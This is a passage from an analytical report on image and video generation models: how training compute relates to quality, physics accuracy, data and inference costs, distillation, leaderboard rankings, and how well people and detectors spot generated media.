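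Ethan He's experience suggests that those experiments need a lot of compute. He moved from Nvidia to xAI in 2025 because Nvidia's Cosmos video model had followed a scaling law and he wanted more chips. He says the biggest improvements often came from fixing small bugs in the data and training code rather than from new algorithms, but teams find more of those bugs when they can train and compare more models. Now that AI can write in hours what used to take weeks, he thinks compute may again limit how fast a team can try its ideas. His account is evidence against claim (c), that progress can continue with total compute held fixed, though it is one engineer's opinion.

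### Why a lower loss may not make a better picture

The loss counts every part of an image equally, but people notice errors in some parts more than in others. Suppose a hand covers 20 of the 3,600 tokens in a 720p image, and the model's error is the same on every token. If a better model halves the error on the hand and changes nothing else, the loss falls by only about 0.3%, but the hand could now have five fingers instead of six. Another model could lower the loss by the same amount by predicting the texture of grass slightly better, and hardly anyone would notice.

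The settings at generation time also change the picture without affecting the loss. Most generators use a technique called guidance, which runs the network with and without the user's text and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = prediction without text + g × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

When g is 1, this is the ordinary prediction. A higher g typically makes the picture follow the text more closely, while a lower g keeps it closer to the range of images in the training data. Two people using the same model can therefore get quite different quality from it. To compare models fairly, Chickering and colleagues had to search for the best g for each model and each quality measure. Larger models and those trained for longer needed less guidance.

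Chickering and colleagues' results are also the best evidence that loss and quality are linked. As training compute grew, every standard quality score they tested improved along a smooth curve, just as the loss did. These scores included FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and CLIPScore, which uses a separate AI model to judge how well an image matches its text. However, the best way to divide compute between model size and data depended on the score. Getting the best FID meant growing the data much faster than the model, while CLIPScore improved most when the model grew faster than the data. To choose between these approaches, a developer would have to know which score is closer to what people like, a question Chickering and colleagues leave to further research.

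Researchers still use the loss because the alternatives also have problems. Yin and colleagues cite the technical papers on Stable Diffusion 3 and Movie Gen to argue that it is a good proxy for quality, but they list the lack of a standard measure of video quality as a limitation of their work. Ge and colleagues treat the loss as a measure of what a model has learned in pretraining, and image scores as something that also depends on later stages. Coding scores also depended on more than pretraining loss, since o3 scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss.

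Quality also covers several skills that improve at different times. On GenEval, which tests whether images match simple instructions, the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the newer FLUX.1-dev both scored 98% when asked for a single object. When the prompt specified where objects should be, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 7% and FLUX.1-dev scored 68%. These models differ in data and methods as well as compute, so the scores don't show how much compute alone contributed. But an overall average can combine a skill that has little room to improve with one that is still improving quickly, and so hide the difference between them.

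### Larger models still get physics wrong

A video model can reach a low loss without learning physics. If a ball falls a little too slowly, each frame still looks almost right, and the error adds very little to the average loss.

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (2024), Kang and colleagues trained video models on simple simulated scenes of moving and colliding objects. The models did very well on scenes like those in their training data, and scaling up helped them handle new combinations of familiar conditions. Scaling up didn't help when conditions fell outside the training range, and the models seemed to imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a general rule.

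In newer tests on realistic video, scale helps with some physics but not the rest. *Principia* (2026) compares the 2-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Nvidia's Cosmos-2.5. The larger model's consistency score was higher by 0.24 on friction, 0.18 on pendulums and 0.13 on inertia. It was lower by 0.09 on restitution (how much speed an object keeps when it bounces), 0.06 on momentum and 0.01 on gravity. None of the five generators tested had an average score above 0.5, and the best-looking models were no more likely to get the physics right than much worse-looking ones.

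Scores on those six tests rose by about 0.07 on average, so scale appears to help. The comparison covers only two models from one family, and a change as small as 0.01 may mean nothing. Still, the lack of improvement on gravity is a poor result for a sevenfold increase in size. Nearly every video shows the effects of gravity, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain it.

*CRONOS* (2026), a test of open-source video models, also found that lifelike motion can be physically implausible. In videos of a falling object, Wan 2.2 scored highest for stable backgrounds and lifelike motion, but its physical plausibility score of 0.47 was below the passing threshold. Only Cosmos3-Super and MiniMax-H3 exceeded that threshold. Results changed substantially when the testers altered the scene or the camera's viewpoint. A model that had learned how objects fall in general should do about equally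 well from any angle. The models that succeeded most often were also generally the least affected by these changes, which suggests that reliability can improve along with ability. Because the test covered only open-source models, its findings may not apply to the best commercial ones.

Part of the difficulty is measuring video quality. Many tests ask another AI model whether a video looks physically plausible. *PVBench* (2026) criticises these judgements as too coarse and instead measures the objects in the videos along 46 dimensions, using 600 prompts. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) takes a similar approach, with 40 controlled tasks in subjects such as mechanics, optics and fluids. It tests eight models on 1,280 videos, or four per task for each model.

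These measurements are more objective, but a ranking of finished models can't isolate the effect of training compute, because each developer also uses different data and methods. A better experiment would run the same physics tests on a family like Luma's or Adobe's, whose models share a design and differ mainly in size and training. It would show whether physical accuracy improves smoothly with the loss or stays flat while the loss falls.

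### What the training videos cost

Video developers also spend heavily on storing and moving data, which FLOP counts leave out. Ethan He estimates that a billion videos of 5 megabytes each would take up 5 petabytes. Developers usually store the compressed latents too, which take up about as much space, so the total can reach tens of petabytes. One of the hosts interviewing He looked up Amazon's cloud prices and found that 5 petabytes would cost about $100,000 a month to store and $230,000 to download once.

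Ethan He puts storage and data transfer at a few million dollars a month in total, well above the cost of the items the host priced. That total is possible if a team downloads its data often. Storing 20 petabytes would cost about $400,000 a month and each complete download about $920,000, so three downloads would bring the monthly bill to about $3.2 million. A company can save a great deal by keeping the data next to its own chips, but AI datacenter builders don't always plan for that much storage.

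For comparison, he describes current video models as having around 20 billion active parameters and training on tens of trillions of tokens, similar to a medium-sized language model. For 20 trillion tokens, the usual estimate (6 × active parameters × tokens) gives 2.4e24 FLOP, which would cost $3.4 million to $6.7 million at Denain and Wu's prices. Attention over long clips could raise both figures several-fold. Even so, a month or two of storage and downloads could cost a sizable fraction of what the final training run does.

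The videos also need captions. Online titles and descriptions often have nothing to do with what a video shows, so developers have another AI model describe each clip in detail. Luma's researchers likewise used AI models to recaption their images. The first captioning models learned from descriptions written by people, whom Nvidia told to write enough for a blind person to picture the scene. Captioning a billion videos takes research compute that isn't counted in the video model's training total.

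These compute requirements are one reason to train an image model first and then turn it into a video model. With the compute needed to train on one five-second 720p clip, a developer can train on about 160 images, each with its own caption, and so teach the model far more about what words mean. Ge and colleagues found some support for this in models trained on both images and video. At small compute budgets, the image loss was lowest with three or four images for every clip. But the video loss was lowest with equal numbers of images and clips, the largest share of video they tried, so images can't replace video entirely.

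Developers can train on less footage by repeating it. Besnier and colleagues trained a model with 135 million parameters on only 55 hours of driving footage instead of 5,500, repeating the clips to keep the amount of training the same. The loss rose from 0.0939 to 0.0980, less than their scaling law predicts from halving the model's size. It rose much more only with 5.5 hours of footage, when each clip was repeated about 2,000 times. They think repetition does so little harm because training adds new noise to a clip each time, so the model never gets exactly the same input twice. Larger models that train for longer will repeat the same footage more often, and the researchers expect new data to matter again for those models.

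## How cheaply can good images and video be made?

A company can train a good image model for less than $1 million, and the finished model can make a picture in under a second. Cheap video models exist too, but they depend more on models that other companies paid to train. This is good evidence for claim (a), that developers can match existing quality with less compute. The evidence for claim (b), that they can reach new levels of quality without larger training runs, is much weaker.

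### What low-budget models cost to train

Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) describes an image model with 6 billion parameters that took 314,000 H800 hours to train. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $628,000. If the chips ran at 30% of an H100's peak speed, training took about 3e23 FLOP, some 300 times less than 1e26 FLOP.

Video can cost even less. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025), from the company HPC-AI Tech, reports that training took about 100,000 hours on Nvidia H200s, or $200,000. The team estimates that Meta's Movie Gen and Step-Video-T2V, another large video model, each cost 5 to 10 times as much. But low-budget developers have also been using more compute. Open-Sora 1.2, from June 2024, was about a tenth the size of 2.0 and took 35,000 H100-hours, according to *The Dawn of Video Generation* (2024).

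Both teams saved money by doing much of their training at low resolution. A training step on 129-frame clips takes Open-Sora 40 times as long at 768 pixels as at 256, mostly because of attention. The model therefore learned motion from low-resolution clips, and a shorter final stage sharpened the picture. Alibaba did about half of Z-Image's pretraining on 256-by-256-pixel images. It also removed near-duplicate images. Searching a billion images for them took about eight hours on eight chips and cost around $130.

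Adobe's Chimera cost even less. Ge and colleagues trained their final model in about 600 H100-days, roughly a twentieth of Z-Image's total. That would cost $22,000 to $43,000 at Denain and Wu's prices. Chimera is competitive with the few-step version of Z-Image on GenEval and on a similar automatic test, DPG-Bench. Those scores are weak evidence of which pictures people would prefer, and the 600 H100-days exclude the smaller runs the team used to work out its scaling laws.

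### How people rank them

Public leaderboards show people two results for the same prompt, without naming the models, and turn the votes into Elo scores. If one model leads another by d points, the chance that a voter prefers it is

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 200 points means winning 76%. Only scores from the same leaderboard are comparable.

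These scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which includes models released up to September 2026:

| Image model | Released | Score | Chance of beating Z-Image Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (highest score) | September 2026 | 1195 | 81% |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 (best open-weight model) | September 2026 | 1035 | 63% |
| FLUX.2 dev | November 2025 | 1000 | 58% |
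| HunyuanImage 3.0 | September 2025 | 944 | 50% |
| Z-Image Turbo | December 2025 | 941 | – |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 888 | 42% |

Z-Image Turbo, the few-step version, does well against much larger open models of about the same age, including Qwen-Image (20 billion parameters), FLUX.2 dev (32 billion) and HunyuanImage 3.0 (80 billion; a version on Tencent's own servers scores 985). It is far behind the leaders, and the gap has grown quickly. It ranked eighth when it came out and is now 80th. The earliest models on the current list that outscore it date from April 2025, so it was about eight months behind at its release, similar to the lag Epoch AI found for small language models.

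Open-Sora 2.0 is harder to rank because it isn't among the 37 models that the voting site Arena (2026) ranked in March 2026. The main evidence for its quality is its developers' own blind test, in which ten professional evaluators compared it with rivals such as Runway's Gen-3 Alpha on 100 prompts. It beat each rival on at least two of three criteria: visual quality, motion and following the prompt. But those rivals were the models available in early 2025. On Arena's list, the best openly licensed model was 202 points behind the leader. In June 2026, the gap was 235 points on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*.

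A month later, the Chinese company MiniMax released the weights of H3, a video model with 33 billion parameters. It scored 1,184 on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, against 1,191 for the leader, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, a gap so small that each would win about half of their head-to-head comparisons. Sutter (2026) reports in *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* that an open model was still in the top three on 13 November.

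One model, H3, accounts for the catch-up, though. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, a newer list for text-to-video, H3 scores 1159 and Pika H3 Flex 1124, while the next open model, LTX-2.5 Fast, scores 939. The gap is similar for animating a still image. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, H3 scores 1133, Hyperflow H3 1120 and LTX-2.5 Fast 912. Judging by their names, Pika H3 Flex and Hyperflow H3 are adaptations of H3. A model may also have been expensive to train even if anyone can download it for free.

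### What the budgets leave out

Open-Sora's $200,000 paid for training an existing image model to generate video. The team started from the weights of Flux, an open image model with 11 billion parameters, so it paid nothing for the compute used to train Flux. Two other AI models, LLaVA-Video and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max, wrote the captions for the training clips. By default, Flux also generates the first frame of each video, and Open-Sora animates it.

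Z-Image relies less on other image models. Alibaba trained it on real images, filtered out AI-generated ones and didn't distil from competitors, partly because training on other models' output can build up errors and make results more alike. But the team used its own AI captioner, and a separate vision-language model rewrites the user's prompt to supply knowledge that the 6-billion-parameter image model lacks. For example, the rewriting model can identify West Lake in Hangzhou from map coordinates alone and describe the scene. The $628,000 covers the image model's training stages, but not the development of the captioner or the rewriting model.

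H3 and Chimera also reuse parts of other models. H3 processes its prompts with all the weights of Qwen3-VL-32B, according to MiniMax, and Chimera uses the autoencoder from Alibaba's Wan 2.1. As with distilled language models, these budgets therefore support claim (a) but can't show how the field would progress if nobody trained the expensive models.

### Larger runs still make better video

Two versions of MAGI-2, a video model from the startup Sand.ai, provide a rough test of claim (b). The preview, released in August 2026, used about 6 billion parameters per token. The full version, released that November, used about 28 billion and was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, three times as many as the preview. By the usual estimate, training compute rose about 14-fold, from 5e22 to 7e23 FLOP, excluding attention.

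The model's average score on four Artificial Analysis tests rose from 998.5 to 1150.3, so voters should prefer the larger version about 71% of the time. It also took first place in image-to-video, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026). Sand.ai says that extra fingers and broken movements, which developers used to fix after pretraining, became much rarer during pretraining. The company also had three more months to improve other things, so scale may not explain all of the gain. Still, the new level of quality came with a much larger training run.

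The two budgets also led to opposite choices about data. Open-Sora's team filtered its clips more strictly at each stage. Sand.ai kept crowds, fast cuts, on-screen text and messy sound because it thought heavy filtering would hide the complexity of the real world. Patel and Han suspected a similar difference between small and large language models.

Even MAGI-2 was cheap by the standards of language models. At Denain and Wu's prices, 7e23 FLOP costs $1 million to $2 million, and the compute for attention might raise that several-fold. Even if a large AI company's stock of chips stopped growing, it could make its video training runs many times bigger without taking much compute from its other work.

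### How a model learns to skip steps

The other large savings come when a trained model generates images or video. A diffusion model follows a curved path from noise to picture. At the start, the noise is compatible with many pictures, so the network's best prediction is a blurry average of them. A standard model takes about 50 small steps and corrects its direction at each one. With four big steps, the same model would go too far in directions that were right only at the start, and the picture would come out blurred or distorted.

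Step distillation trains a student model to generate pictures in fewer, larger steps than its teacher model. In the simplest version, the teacher takes many small steps from a noisy picture, and the student learns to reach the same endpoint in one step. Alibaba used a different method, distribution matching distillation, for Z-Image Turbo. The student generates pictures in a few steps, and training makes them more like the pictures the teacher tends to make. The student doesn't have to reproduce the teacher's exact result for each sample of noise.

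Cutting the number of steps from 50 to 4 reduces the network's work 12.5-fold. Guidance normally needs two runs of the network per step, so 50 guided steps take 100 runs. Z-Image Turbo takes 8 runs, which is also a 12.5-fold reduction. A student model that learned to produce the guided result directly in 4 runs would reduce the work 25-fold.

The whole job speeds up by less than that, because the system still has to read the prompt and decode the final latent. Suppose those two tasks took 4% of the original time. A 12.5-fold cut in the rest would then make generation

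1 / (0.04 + 0.96/12.5) ≈ 8.6

times as fast.

### What the student loses

When Alibaba first tried the standard form of this method, the images had blurred textures and shifted colours. The team found that training had two parts. One built the effects of guidance into the student, which was mainly what made few-step generation possible. The other kept the student's images close to the teacher's, which prevented visual defects. Giving each part its own noise schedule restored the detail and colour. The team then added reinforcement learning (RL) to match people's preferences.

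Artificial Analysis has scores for several full models and their few-step versions:

| Model | Full version | Few-step version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Large | 838 | 721 | −117 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 839 | 828 | −11 |
| FLUX.2 dev (Turbo) | 1000 | 998 | −2 |
| Cosmos3-Super, images | 986 | 971 | −15 |
| Cosmos3-Super, image-to-video without sound | 1244 | 1263 | +19 |
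| Z-Image | 876 | 941 | +65 |

The quality penalty for using fewer steps was large for Stable Diffusion 3 in early 2024 and has almost disappeared in newer pairs of models. Differences of about 10 points could be chance. Z-Image Turbo's 65-point gain probably comes from its extra RL, since fewer steps wouldn't improve a picture by themselves.

Votes can't reveal a loss of variety, because each voter sees only one picture from each model. If a teacher model generates 50 breeds when people ask for a dog and its student generates only 10, each of the student's dogs could still win its vote. Distribution matching tends to cause this loss, because training corrects the student when it makes a picture the teacher is unlikely to make, but does little when it leaves out likely ones.

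Fine-tuning can also narrow the range of what a model readily does. Alibaba deliberately narrowed Z-Image this way before distilling it, giving up some variety for more consistent quality. Sand.ai noticed that fine-tuning MAGI-2 for a more cinematic look made it harder to trigger reasoning the model could do after pretraining, such as solving a Sudoku inside a video without help from a language model.

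Extra training can also save generation compute by making a good result more likely on the first try. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares RL with generating 16 images and letting another AI model pick the best. On an older Nvidia A100 chip, the 16 images take 28.7 seconds and a single image from the RL-trained model takes 1.75 seconds. The RL training takes about 2,000 chip-hours, so it saves compute overall only after roughly 267,000 prompts, or about 36,000 with a newer method. For fewer prompts, generating 16 images uses less compute and gives most of the same improvement.

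### Smaller latents and cheaper attention

A stronger autoencoder gives the network fewer tokens to process. Open-Sora's team built one that shrinks height and width 32-fold instead of 8-fold. Because the older design also groups its latent into 2-by-2 squares, the number of tokens in a five-second clip falls 4-fold, from 76,000 to 19,000. By the cost formula in the previous section, with a width of 3,072, each run of the network then takes

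(76,000 × (7 + 76,000/3,072)) / (19,000 × (7 + 19,000/3,072)) ≈ 9.6

times less compute. That fits the team's measurement that generation became more than 10 times as fast.

However, the fast version made worse videos. Each token had to hold more information, which made the latents harder for the video model to learn, and the team ran out of compute before training fully converged. H3 reaches the same 32-fold reduction by combining a 16-fold autoencoder with 2-by-2 squares, and it is near the top of the leaderboards. So a 32-fold reduction can produce good videos, but getting there took better latents, more training or both.

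Strong compression makes small text and distant faces hard to recover. H3 therefore makes a 768p clip first, then runs the main model again on that clip and the original instructions to produce a 2K version. MAGI-2 also makes a smaller clip first, then uses a separate model to enlarge it to 1080p. These second passes use up some of the compute saved.

Sparse attention saves compute by comparing each token with only some of the others. With 76,000 tokens, attention takes about 78% of the network's compute, so removing it would cut the total by a factor of 4.5. With 19,000 tokens, attention takes only 47%, and removing it would cut the total by a factor of 1.9 at most. A developer that has already compressed its latents has fewer tokens to process and therefore gains much less from sparse attention, so multiplying the savings measured separately for each technique overstates their combined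 effect. MiniMax trained H3 to use sparse attention, but the first public release runs only with full attention.

### Nvidia's half-frame demonstration

At the IFA trade show in September 2026, Nvidia demonstrated a faster way to generate video. The system generates 30 frames for each second of video at reduced resolution, using 4-bit numbers. A second AI model enlarges those frames and adds new ones between them to reach 60 a second. According to Creative Bloq's *I saw NVIDIA's new AI video tool*, the time to make a two-second full-HD clip fell from about 6 minutes 30 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds.

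That is a 4.6-fold speed-up. The 4-bit arithmetic alone would have roughly halved the time, so the other changes contributed a further speed-up of about 2.3-fold. If compute were proportional to the number of frames, halving the frames would reduce it at most 2-fold, and a 12.5-fold saving from step distillation would become 25-fold. Full attention can make the saving larger, because the compute it needs grows faster than the number of frames, but filling in the missing frames also takes some compute.

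These are Nvidia's own figures from one short clip. Nvidia hadn't yet released the frame-generation software when Creative Bloq wrote about it, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test. Nvidia's presenter said there was no visible difference from a fully generated clip, and Creative Bloq's reviewer saw none in the demonstration. The reviewer expects problems with fast movement, hair and fabric, and is sure there will be visible errors if the original clip has only 10 to 15 frames a second. The software guesses each in-between frame from its neighbours, so it can miss anything that starts and ends between two generated frames.

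### What people can run at home

A good image model now fits on an ordinary gaming computer: Z-Image Turbo needs less than 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. On an H800 datacenter chip, it makes an image in under a second, so at $2 per chip-hour, 1,000 images cost less than 60 cents of chip time. Alibaba lists it at $5 per 1,000 images, compared with about $211 for GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst. That 42-fold difference includes profit margins and anything else OpenAI's service does, so it doesn't measure the difference in compute.

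Top-quality video models are harder to run locally. At 16 bits per parameter, H3's weights take up 66 gigabytes of memory. A program can cut that to 40 gigabytes by calculating the values that about 13 billion of the parameters produce once and storing them, but the 32-billion-parameter model that processes the prompt needs memory too. MiniMax's sample setup uses four graphics chips. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would make H3 much easier to fit in memory, with some loss of accuracy.

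Home users also don't get the whole system. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* notes that MiniMax kept back the 2K module and the software that turns a user's material into detailed instructions. MiniMax calls that software critical to the quality of the result. Local clips stop at 768p. The licence doesn't allow companies with revenue of $20 million or more to use the model commercially.

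Speed is another limit. Nvidia's demonstration ran on a chip for personal computers and took about 43 seconds to generate each second of video. At that rate, one attempt at a ten-second shot would take about seven minutes.

### How much more these methods can save

Most of the savings at generation time have a floor:

| Method | Saving already demonstrated | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer steps | 50 to 4, or 12.5-fold | at most 4-fold, at one step |
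| Building in guidance | 2 runs per step to 1, or 2-fold | nothing |
| Lower precision | 16 bits to 4, about 2-fold in Nvidia's demonstration | two more halvings at most, with growing errors |
| Generating fewer frames | 60 a second to 30, or about 2-fold | little, since 15 a second already causes visible errors |
| Stronger compression | 76,000 tokens to 19,000, or about 10-fold | no fixed limit, but more detail to restore |

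A developer that still uses 50 steps and an older autoencoder can make its model far cheaper to run within a year or so, but it can't repeat those savings the year after. A fall in video prices from these changes would therefore be a poor guide to later prices.

Improving the network is a more repeatable way to save compute. Z-Image Turbo has less than a third of the parameters of Qwen-Image, which came out four months earlier, yet it has a higher score. There is no obvious barrier to further gains of this kind, but finding them takes experiments, and developers can also use better methods to build larger models. The full version of MAGI-2 uses almost five times as many parameters per token as the preview did, so each run of the network takes more compute.

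Longer clips also use up the savings. By the same formula, a 30-second 720p video with full attention takes about 30 times as much compute per step as a 5-second one. That increase is more than twice the 12.5-fold saving from cutting 50 steps to 4. Forms of attention that need less compute help most with long clips. Chimera was trained only on five-second clips but can generate 30-second ones, and its FID score for image quality is 6.5% worse in the last five seconds.

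## How much visual realism is left to gain?

Generated still images have little realism left to gain, at least for someone who looks at one picture for a few seconds. When people try to tell the newest ones from photographs, they do barely better than guessing. They do somewhat better with video. These tests don't measure much of what makes a picture or clip useful.

### What the detection test measures

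In the usual test of visual realism, people see real and generated images one at a time and judge whether each is real. If half are generated, guessing gets 50% right. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) defines images as more photorealistic the less accurately people classify them in this test. This definition does not rely on people's opinions of what looks real.

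A simple model makes the scores easier to read. Suppose people can really tell for a share s of the images and guess on the rest:

accuracy = s + (1 − s)/2

With an accuracy of 71%, s is 42%. With 54%, it is only 8%.

*People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* (Emberson and Das, Epoch AI, 3 December 2026) reports that US adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney, a popular image generator, about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%. If these figures measure accuracy on an even mix of real and AI-generated images, where guessing would score 50%, people's margin above chance has shrunk by more than four-fifths.

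The wording suggests, though, that the figures may count only generated images, in which case the answers for real photographs matter too. People who can't tell the two apart call the same share of each fake, so the percentage of generated images they catch and the percentage of real photographs they recognise add up to 100. Catching 54% of generated images is no better than guessing if people recognise 46% of real photographs, but well above guessing if they recognise 75%. Sample size also matters when a score is this close to chance. Sampling error alone could produce a four-point gap with 600 independent judgements, but almost certainly not with several thousand.

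### Why the image studies disagree

Earlier studies found similar scores. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues at Microsoft analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 people in an online quiz. Participants were right 62% of the time, doing best on portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes.

In Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people scored 54% on a test that used portraits made with Midjourney v7. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, on the grounds that people who post generated pictures online also choose their best ones. That is reasonable for a study of deception, but it means the score reflects Pavão's selection as well as Midjourney's ability, so the drop from 62% to 54% is not a reliable measure of a year's progress.

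Kamali and colleagues measured how much such choices matter in an experiment with 50,444 participants and 749,828 answers. They made over 3,000 images with Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and kept 450 that didn't look fake at first glance. Participants saw these and 149 real photographs, with viewing times ranging from one second to unlimited. Accuracy depended on the complexity of the scene, the kinds of faults in the image, the viewing time and whether a person had selected the image. Two studies of the same generator could therefore report quite different accuracy rates.

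The mix of images also affects accuracy. Three-quarters of the images in that collection were generated, so someone who called every image fake would be right 75% of the time on a random draw. Epoch AI's comparison is more useful than a series of separate studies because it compares old and new models directly, though its result still depends on which images from each model people saw.

### The same test for video

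Video tests vary even more:

| Study | Clip length | Sound | Generated clips caught | Real clips recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues, 2025 | 8–12 seconds | no | 57% | 64% | 60% |
| Xue and colleagues, November 2025 | short, on a loop | no | – | – | 62.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, December 2025 | about 3 to over 20 seconds | where available | – | – | 87.5% |
| Runway, January 2026 | 5 seconds | not stated | 56.1% | 58.0% | 57.1% |
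| Shykula and colleagues, September 2026 | 5 seconds | no | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64.3% |

The last overall figure is the average of the two columns before it.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested clips of one person speaking in public, made with seven recent models. Viewers caught 52.6% of the fakes and recognised 76.0% of the real videos. By the rule above, these viewers could tell the difference fairly often, because the two rates add up to 128.6 rather than the 100 expected from guessing, but they were reluctant to call anything fake. The paper nevertheless describes 52.6% as near chance and is subtitled "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". The clips were much harder to judge than older deepfakes, where viewers caught about 70 to 75% of the fakes and recognised real videos about equally well.

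Runway's *The Turing Reel* tested the company's own model, Gen-4.5, on 1,043 people and reported that over 90% of them couldn't reliably tell its clips from real video. Reliably meant getting at least 15 of 20 clips right. Someone who is right 65% of the time would miss that mark in about three tests out of four, so missing it doesn't show that a person can't tell the difference. The overall score of 57.1% is a better measure of how well people could tell. Runway deserves credit for generating each clip only once instead of picking the best of several attempts, but it started each clip from a frame of real video, which gave the model a real image to work from.

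In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 viewers recognized 79% of clips animated from a still image as AI-generated, but only 43% of clips made from text alone. The study used a different model for each method, LTX Video for the animated images and Google's Veo 3 for text, so the gap doesn't show that animating an image is the weaker method. The clips were also the best of several attempts.

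In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 US adults judged everyday scenes made with Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Midjourney. The 62.5% result is probably the best single figure for ordinary viewers in late 2025, because the sample was large, quotas kept it close to the US population in age, gender and race, and no developer was testing its own product. However, the researchers screened the clips for realism.

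Viewers did far better in *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The generated clips imitated ASMR videos, which people watch for soothing sights and sounds such as close-up cutting, brushing and tapping. Ten viewers reached 81% accuracy on Veo 3.1-Fast and 91% on two older open models. These clips require fine detail in how materials behave and sound, which ordinary clips don't. However, some of the viewers were video-generation researchers, and the reported scores are not quite consistent. The F1 score, which combines missed fakes and false alarms, was about 70%, but those accuracies would imply 85% or higher on an even mix of real and generated clips. The mix may have been uneven, which would make the high accuracy less impressive.

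#### Open and closed models

How much realism is left to gain depends on the model as well as the test. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the first frame of real footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies, then had reviewers judge the resulting clips. The reviewers labelled 68.6% of the clips from open models as generated, compared with 52.9% of those from closed models and 40.7% of those from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. Open models therefore had visible room to improve as recently as August 2026, even if the best closed ones had little left on this test.

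More compute per clip doesn't necessarily close such a gap. Shykula and colleagues report that Alibaba's Wan 2.2 takes about 33 minutes to generate a five-second clip on one Nvidia H200 chip, while a distilled version of LTX 2.3, which came out eight months later, takes about 3 minutes. Voters on Artificial Analysis rate LTX 2.3 slightly higher, at 1,120 against 1,106. This further supports claim (a), that developers can match existing quality with less compute, although the votes measure preference rather than realism.

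### What a score near chance leaves out

A score near 50% limits further gains, but only on that test. If people already guess on 92% of images, a model trained with a hundred times the compute can fool them only on the other 8%. A developer whose chip supply stopped growing would therefore lose almost nothing on this measure.

Viewers' accuracy can fall below 50%, but that doesn't make the video more realistic in any useful sense. In Runway's test, people were right only 45 to 47% of the time on animals and architecture, so they chose the generated clip as real more often than the real one. They may have had a mistaken idea of what fake video looks like. Similarly, Sarfraz and colleagues found that viewers called genuine nature footage fake about half the time.

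Accuracy also varied widely between images in Pavão's test, from 26% to 87%. Each picture got about 39 answers, so luck can't explain a range that wide. People spent 7.3 seconds on a typical image. Quick answers were close to random, but those that took more than about 15 seconds were more often right than wrong. An advertiser or film editor looks at a picture for much longer than that and is more likely to notice flaws.

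Testing only the best images hides another possible improvement, which is reliability. If a tester keeps one image in seven, the model could produce images of that quality several times more often without its best ones looking any better. The detection score would hardly change, but users would need far fewer attempts to get a usable picture.

Test designers also tend to leave out difficult material, usually for good reasons. Shykula and colleagues rejected any source video with more than one face or with visible text, because captions and logos could give away the answer. A model that garbles text could therefore still do very well on their test.

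### Can experts or software still tell?

Training makes people slightly better at telling real images from AI-generated ones, mainly because they mistake fewer real images for fakes. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* tested 32 US government analysts before and after a 30-minute lesson. Their overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, and their accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points. If the test used equal numbers of real and AI-generated images, their accuracy on the AI-generated ones rose by only about 4 points.

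TechSpot reports a study in which even "super recognizers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, were only marginally better than others at spotting generated ones. In the study by Xue and colleagues, people who used generative AI more were also more overconfident about their own skill.

Automated detectors currently do no better than people on new video models. Researchers usually score a detector by the chance that it rates a random generated clip as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The nine detectors in *DF26* scored 76–94% on an older collection of face-swapped videos but 44–70% on the new clips. One detector scored 34.5% on clips from the closed models, which means it usually rated the real clip as more suspicious. Liang and colleagues found a similar drop with seven detectors, from 68–99% on older public tests to averages of 44–57% on their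 crisis videos.

All nine detectors were trained on face swaps from a 2019 collection, so they learned the traces that older software leaves. Their results therefore don't prove that generated video is now free of flaws. A detector trained on clips from the new models might do much better until the next model came out.

Generated clips are even harder to detect once they have been shared on social media. When Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to a clip as it spreads online, the share of generated clips that specially trained AI models caught fell from 46.0% to 1.4%. Hidden traces are therefore useful for detection only if they survive those changes.

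### The faults that remain and what they depend on

Prompt-following has the clearest link to training compute. In the Luma AI experiments described earlier, automatic scores for how well images matched their text rose smoothly with training compute. Released video models now follow ordinary prompts well. In *Omni-Judge* (2026), people rated how well clips made from 300 prompts matched the text, and Sora 2 averaged 4.73 and Veo 3 averaged 4.45.

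The same raters gave much lower marks, 3.41 and 3.60, for matching sound to movement. Sora 2 sometimes produced speech while the speaker's lips stayed still, and Veo 3 added the sound of typing to hands that weren't moving. Detection tests that use silent video can't pick up this fault, so a model can pass them and still produce videos that people recognize as fake with the sound on. Sora 2 and Veo 3 differ in too many ways for the ratings to tie the problem to either compute or data.

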